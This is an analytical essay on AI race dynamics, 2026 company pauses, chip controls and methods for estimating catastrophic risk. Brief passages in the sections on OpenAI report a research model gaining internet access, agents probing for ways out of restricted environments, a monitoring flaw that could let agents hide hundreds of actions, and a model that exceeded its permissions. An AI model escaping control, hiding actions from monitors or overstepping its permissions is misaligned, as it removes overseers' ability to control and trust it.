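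They first set out why a government might think otherwise. It might believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a hostile owner would be terrible, and that rivals are already racing. If AI can also speed up AI research, even a small lead might grow quickly. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, two countries score 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

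These payoffs leave out the risk that racing creates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country racing alone has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, that two racing countries have a 50 per cent chance, and that a catastrophe has a payoff of 0, no worse than losing the race.

| What a country does | Rival holds back, no risk | Rival races, no risk | Rival holds back, with risk | Rival races, with risk |
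|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |

With the risk included, a country does best to do what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 62.5 per cent likely to do the same. Trust now matters, which it didn't in the original dilemma. If catastrophe is far worse than losing, with a payoff of −20 for example, holding back is better even against a rival certain to race, with an expected payoff of −8 compared with −9.

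Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. They recommend cooperation, and perhaps careful deterrence, as ways to get most of the benefits with much less risk. The best objection, which they partly concede, is that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, and a government cannot easily check whether a foreign laboratory is holding back. They answer that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. This seems right, but a government that misjudges its rival may not get another chance. Reliable inspection of data centres would do more to settle the disagreement than better arguments.

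### What companies changed in 2026

Companies and governments have made many announcements about slowing or controlling AI. An announcement may come with a change in what AI can do, when it can do it or who can use it, or it may be only a statement of intent.

| Measure | What it altered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic removes its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Stated intent |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training, August | Date, by about two weeks for the models concerned |
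| OpenAI pauses training of its best models, September | Date, by less than a month, and the models' own access to the internet |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Access, by a few weeks |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | Date, by at least six weeks |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November | Date, probably by a week or less |
| Companies sign a White House accord, September | Stated intent |
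| The United States and China agree to talk, September and November | Stated intent |
| The United States tightens its chip controls, November | Access to chips, and perhaps the date at which Chinese companies reach a capability |

No company is known to have given up a capability for good.

#### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had a serious security incident involving its own AI agents, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and the company later said it had restarted on 28 August.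 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued throughout.

OpenAI says the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for the delays. It says monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needs. With a fixed supply of chips, that means about 17 per cent fewer tasks. The two-week pause took up only 4 per cent of a year, so if the monitoring continues, it may slow the work it covers by more than the pause did.

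The September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and the internal use of these models. The public learned of this three weeks later.

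A pause of less than a month barely changes when a capability arrives. If the change in training conditions works, it may matter more. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

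OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the tasks and permissions it had been given (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than seven weeks after the planned release (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers got access, and developer prices were 20 per cent lower than for the original GPT-6 Astra (Webtekno, *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*).

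The public waited a few weeks for a better Astra and had the previous one in the meantime. If GPT-6.2 really keeps to its permissions better than GPT-6.1 did, the cancellation also changed what kind of model people got, which would be a more valuable result than the delay.

#### Anthropic's promises and delays

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had long promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Outsiders can no longer hold the company to that commitment, though dropping it did not by itself speed up development.

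In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a second part, published on 30 November, he disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that the company had moved staff to security and monitoring, delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

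Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build more capable successors, to keep each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic sets the 14-day wait for itself, unlike the speed limits in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model.

A rough calculation suggests that a 14-day wait would slow progress only slightly. Suppose that researchers work twice as fast with the new model as with its predecessor. During the wait they do 14 days' work at the old pace instead of 28. They need seven days with the new model to catch up, so the next one arrives a week late. A 90-day wait would delay it by about six weeks. Doubling the pace is a large gain to assume from one model to the next. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, and the older model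 would provide some of that help anyway. The wait may still be useful if people spend it finding out whether the new model is safe to trust with research.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful about all this. It objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and again on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

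These are fair complaints, but even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. In October it also agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, which could make later claims easier to check. The record doesn't suggest that Anthropic's promises predict its conduct well in either direction. In February it weakened its commitment to pause, and in November it delayed a model without being obliged to.

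### What governments changed

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord in September 2026. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but does not rule out regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It was still voluntary in early December. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law, which is a weak incentive when companies are racing each other.

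Congress may go further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises the problem of defining superintelligence. Computers have exceeded people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvements across many tasks amount to superintelligence. The bill would make the ban permanent, whereas OpenAI prefers limits that rise as safety techniques improve.

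Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a binding law would need many Republican votes or the president's consent.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. According to the US Treasury secretary, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in China in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The agreement also covers only how armies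 use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Regular talks could help each side judge whether the other is racing, which decided the outcome in the example above, but so far neither government has accepted a limit on development.

#### Controls on chips

Chip controls are the only government measure here with legal force, but they don't always take effect. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

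The replacement, announced on 16 November, closes a gap in the older American controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent time on the same chips in other countries. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sellers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with headquarters in the United States can be exempt.

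The threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power in unconnected places. That would work poorly for training a leading model, which needs many chips working together, but better for running copies of a finished one. The United States also allows some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200 chips, so it is restricting access without ending it. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence, and it is too early to measure any effect.

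Even if the rule delays Chinese AI, it won't necessarily make the world's AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list slowing competitors as one of the two priorities of a country that races. An American company with a longer lead could use the extra time for safety research, or it could stay further ahead. The controls make restraint easier for the leader but don't require it.

### How much time one developer can buy

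A developer that pauses delays only its own models. If it leads by two months and pauses for six weeks, the world's most advanced AI arrives six weeks later. If it pauses for a year, a rival catches up after two months, and the other ten months add no further delay. The total delay is the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter, so a company that isn't ahead causes none. As with the unilateralist's curse, the timing depends on the least cautious developer capable of building the technology.

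In his second essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download and run an open model, while the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers.

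| Who holds back | Who catches up | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| The leading American company | Another American company | A few months at most |
| All the American companies | Chinese companies | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| All developers of closed models | Developers of open models | About four months |

The four-month gap is an imperfect guide for several reasons, some suggesting that the true gap is longer and others that it is shorter. Such comparisons rely mostly on test scores, and a developer can train a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at real work. An open model with the same score as a closed one might therefore be further behind than it looks, or might lack the ability that makes the closed one dangerous.

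A lag measured from release dates also leaves out any time companies spend testing their models in private. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. An open model that matched Mythos in October would come four months after its release but eight months after Anthropic had the model.

The lag might also change if the leaders stopped. Developers of open models can learn from closed ones by studying published results or by training on their answers. Without a leader to copy, they might slow down, and the pause would gain more than four months. Or they might attract the customers, investors and researchers that the leaders had lost, and speed up. Past lags were measured while the leaders kept going, so we can't tell from them which would happen.

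The average also doesn't show that releasing an open model is a safety risk of a different kind. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous use when it discovers one, but nobody can take back an open model once people have downloaded it. There may therefore be only four months to prepare for a capability before everyone has it permanently.

Whether a few months is enough depends on the danger. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during its delay, so a few months can do a lot to protect computers against attack. But most vaccines take years to develop and test.

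## What survival so far and expert forecasts can tell us

The value of a few months' delay also depends on how likely a disaster is in the meantime. No invention has yet devastated civilization in Bostrom's sense, and he attributes that to luck. An optimist could read the same record as evidence that such inventions are very rare or nonexistent.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a simple rule for cases like this. If something could have happened in each of *n* trials and never did, the chance that it happens in the next one is

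1 / (*n* + 2)

People have had nuclear weapons since 1945, so let each of the 81 years since then be a trial. The chance of devastation next year is then 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. Every further safe year lowers the estimate slightly, so the chance of getting through the next 50 years is

82/83 × 83/84 × … × 131/132 = 82/132

or about 62 per cent. That leaves a 38 per cent chance of devastation.

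These figures are less informative than they look. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, the chance per trial is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. This gives civilization a 50 per cent chance of ending in the first year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives this assumption as the reason the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Applied in 1945, the rule would have given civilization about a 1.2 per cent chance of lasting until today.

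The results are very different for people who start with a lower estimate and then learn from the same 81 years:

| Estimate for the first year | Estimate for next year | Estimate for the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.55% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 4% |

Civilization's survival so far is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, because at that risk it would have had only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting this long. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 92 per cent, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk that low.

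The starting date matters just as much. Here are the results of Laplace's original rule for four dates:

| Counting from | Safe years | Next year | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first humans | About 200,000 | 0.0005% | 0.025% |
| The start of the Industrial Revolution, about 1760 | 266 | 0.4% | 16% |
| The first nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 1.2% | 38% |
| Gene editing with CRISPR, 2012 | 14 | 6% | 77% |

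*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows that the rule's answer can depend even on the unit of time. After a decade without earthquakes, the rule gives a 33 per cent chance of one in the next decade if the decade counts as one trial, but 48 per cent if each year does. Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula gives the chance of an event in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one, as 1 − 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). The chance of devastation over 50 years is still 38 per cent under this formula, so the unit makes little difference here. But they warn that their formula is also a poor guide when the record is short and people have good reason to expect a long wait.

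Laplace's rule assigns zero probability to the view that Bostrom's urn contains no black ball. However long the safe record, the rule makes eventual devastation certain, because the chance of avoiding it for another *t* years, 82/(82 + *t*), approaches zero as *t* grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses this feature and some adjustments that give more sensible predictions. One can, for example, assign half of the initial probability to a yearly chance of exactly zero. After 81 safe years, that half grows to 98.8 per cent, and the chance of devastation in the next 50 years falls from 38 per cent to less than half a per cent.

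That result is too optimistic because it compares zero risk with Laplace's absurdly high initial estimate. If we instead compare zero risk with the estimate that started at 0.1 per cent, the 81 years of survival raise the probability of zero risk only from 50 to 52 per cent. So survival so far is very weak evidence that no black ball lies ahead.

All these calculations assume that the yearly chance stays constant, but new inventions change it. We can learn something from the years since 1945 about living with nuclear weapons, but almost nothing about a pathogen that nobody could make until last year. The answer also depends mostly on what one counts as a trial. One could count progress instead of years. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, those years would count as 100 trials instead of 10, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of devastation at 55 per cent instead of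 11.

### The anthropic shadow

The record might also be biased, because if an invention had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this leads people to underestimate such dangers. They mainly discuss natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period, and people have a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 2,000 such planets, 1,000 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 100 of those. Adding the 1,000 planets without an eruption, 1,100 would still have people, and only 9 per cent of these would have had an eruption. Anyone who took 9 per cent as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving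 an eruption approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity.

Most events that Bostrom counts as devastation would leave billions of people alive to record them, so the effect would be small. If people survived nine out of ten eruptions, the factor in the example would be only 1.06.

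The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the effect is irrelevant even for extinction. He agrees that survivors will tend to find unusually few eruptions in their past. But long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he argues that the two effects cancel. Suppose that people have lasted for 11 periods with one eruption, and compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period:

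| | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 9% | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 9%, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 50%, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 9%, by 72 to 1 |

Getting one head in 11 coin tosses also favours a 9 per cent chance of heads over a 50 per cent chance by 72 to 1, so the survivors can treat their history like any other series of trials. On Thomas's reading, Ćirković and colleagues focus on the evidence in the middle row and neglect the evidence in the top row.

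Thomas argues that people's survival can be evidence even though they are bound to find that they have survived. He compares Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens her. Only Jill could have looked at Earth and found it dead. But they both know that Earth has survived and how many eruptions it has had, so they have the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same conclusion.

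Survivorship bias does occur in other cases. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that they all reached 100. If he had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Thomas argues that Jack is not in the position of the researcher who sought out survivors.

This seems persuasive, but it relies on a principle that Thomas admits is controversial. He thinks people should match their confidence in an event to its known chance, without adjusting for how many people will exist if it happens. The *doomsday argument* depends on such an adjustment. If each of us is a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the argument goes, we are probably not among the very earliest, so vastly more people are unlikely to follow. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to conclude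 that the yearly risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2 per cent, or at least 9.5 per cent over 50 years. Someone who accepts Thomas's principle has no reason to believe that estimate.

If survival counts as evidence, the natural risk of extinction must be low. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who found that humans would be about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the yearly risk of extinction were one in 100 million than if it were 7 in 100,000. This is reassuring about natural risks such as asteroids. The record for recent inventions is too short to offer the same reassurance, even if it is unbiased.

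### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

Smaller disasters are much more common than devastation, so they might reveal a trend sooner. The economist Robin Hanson doubts the common belief that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more harm. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes.

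Hanson adds two supporting remarks. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg plotted an index of weapon lethality and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

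Kelly's claim is more plausible than it sounds, because fire has always been available. In 2003 a man with a container of flammable liquid set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. But harm per dollar may understate the danger from nuclear weapons because, as a commenter on Hanson's post points out, a thief doesn't pay what it cost to build the weapon.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many people the worst attacks by individuals and small groups killed in each decade, and how much money, time and training it took to do a given amount of harm. The second measure would be more useful, because it can fall before anybody attacks. For pathogens, researchers could repeat the same test every few years, asking people with a fixed level of training to try to make a harmless virus. They would need similar figures for defence, since pathogens that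 are easier to make matter less if vaccines also arrive faster.

Anyone tracking only deaths would be slow to notice a change. Suppose that 50 people a year try to kill as many others as they can, and that a terrible new weapon becomes available to one in 1,000 of them. It would take about 14 years to reach an even chance that somebody had used it.

Hanson's doubt is a good answer to anyone who says that the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable, but it doesn't do much to answer Bostrom, who doesn't rely on a trend. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the death toll from lone attackers would have looked stable until somebody discovered that a nuclear weapon could be made with glass and a battery. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme scenarios can favour less governance as well as more, and he thinks existing institutions handle them especially badly.

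### The silent sky

Astronomers can in principle check Earth's record of asteroid impacts by counting craters on the Moon, where the record doesn't depend on anyone's survival. The equivalent check for inventions would be to count how many other civilizations survived theirs, but astronomers haven't found any other civilizations so far.

Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) argued that something must prevent almost all dead matter from ever producing life that lasts and spreads through space. This obstacle could be behind us, if life or intelligence almost never arises, or it could be ahead of us. Bostrom considers both possibilities in *Where are they*. For the obstacle to be a technology, he writes, nearly every advanced civilization must discover it, and its discovery must lead "almost universally to existential disaster" (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi*, 2008).

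This would be the best evidence anyone has that every route to advanced technology ends in devastation. But the destruction would have to be very close to universal. Suppose that 1,000 civilizations have arisen in our galaxy. If each had a 99 per cent chance of destroying itself, we would expect about ten to survive, and the chance that none did would be about one in 23,000. For a silent galaxy to be even 50 per cent likely, each civilization's chance of survival could be no more than about one in 1,400, or one in 1.4 million if a million had arisen. If just 1 per cent of the 1,000 reached the stars by a route without the fatal technology, there would again be about ten to find.

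It is hard to believe that anything could devastate civilizations so reliably, since they would presumably have had different bodies, histories and governments, and some would have noticed the danger and tried to avoid it. But they needn't all have met the same technology. If each route contained a different black ball, devastation would be unavoidable even though no particular invention was.

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes AI as the common cause. AI fits that role awkwardly, because an AI that outlived its makers might itself spread through space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that a civilization that gets past the dangerous stage should at least send out quiet probes or archives. Others blame industry in general. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference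 considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, reports a thermodynamic argument that every technological society inevitably ruins its own habitat. He replies that technology could develop more sustainably.

#### Why silence may need no explanation

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, question whether the silence is surprising. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fraction with planets, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and so on. Using a single best guess for each factor can easily give a large number. But some of the factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so the average estimate can be large even when there is a good chance that nobody else exists.

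Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and the chance that a star produces a civilization is equally likely to be 10^−9, 10^−11, 10^−13 or 10^−15. The expected number of civilizations is then 100, 1, 0.01 or 0.0001, which averages about 25. Yet the chance that the galaxy is empty is 59 per cent, mainly because emptiness is almost certain in two of the four cases.

This greatly weakens the argument that the silence means civilizations destroy themselves. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that practically all civilizations do so. If they were sure that about 25 civilizations would otherwise be out there, the silence would make them almost certain of it. With the uncertainty in the example, the silence raises their estimate only to 16 per cent. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord go further and call pessimism based on the silence unfounded, although the example does support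 a small increase in pessimism.

It also shows why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless. If scientists found life there that began independently, they could rule out the two lowest chances, and the belief in doom would rise to 38 per cent. Biologists disagree about how improbable the steps to intelligence were. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues against the model in which intelligence required several extremely unlikely steps. It presents this as a reason to doubt the Great Filter argument, which it says depends on the model. But if intelligence evolves easily and civilizations would be easy to detect, our failure to detect any is harder to explain without a danger ahead of us.

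### What forecasters expect

Since neither history nor astronomy provides a usable number, researchers have asked people for their judgement. The largest structured attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They explained their estimates and tried to persuade one another. The median estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*:

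| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' forecast comes to about a 0.29 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, and the superforecasters' to about 0.12 per cent. Laplace's rule, counting from 1945, gives a 50 per cent chance by 2100. So even the experts, the more pessimistic group, thought the danger much smaller than the rule implies.

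The two groups differed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. The experts know more about the technologies, but people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying one. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, which may be poor preparation for judging an event without precedent.

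Events will not soon show which group was right, either. The experts' estimate implied a 98.9 per cent chance of getting through the first four years without catastrophe, and the superforecasters' implied 99.5 per cent, so both groups predicted the safe passage of those years almost equally well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term events that stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

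The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This removes one reason for trusting either group over the other, but it doesn't show whether 1 or 6 per cent is the better estimate of extinction risk.

The main weakness of these forecasts as evidence about governance is that the headline questions were not conditional on any policy, so each participant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe had to include a guess about what governments would do. One expert might answer 20 per cent because she expects a 35 per cent risk without strict new controls, a 5 per cent risk with them, and an even chance that governments adopt them. Another might answer 20 per cent because he thinks governments make no difference.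 The median doesn't show this disagreement about whether governance matters.

A tournament could instead ask for two estimates, one if a particular treaty is in force by 2035 and one if it isn't. The difference between them might not show the treaty's effect, though. Governments are more likely to sign a strict treaty once the danger has become obvious, so forecasters might correctly expect more catastrophes in worlds with the treaty, even if it reduces the risk in every one of them. It would be better to ask about a treaty whose entry into force depends on something unrelated to the danger, such as a close vote in one legislature.
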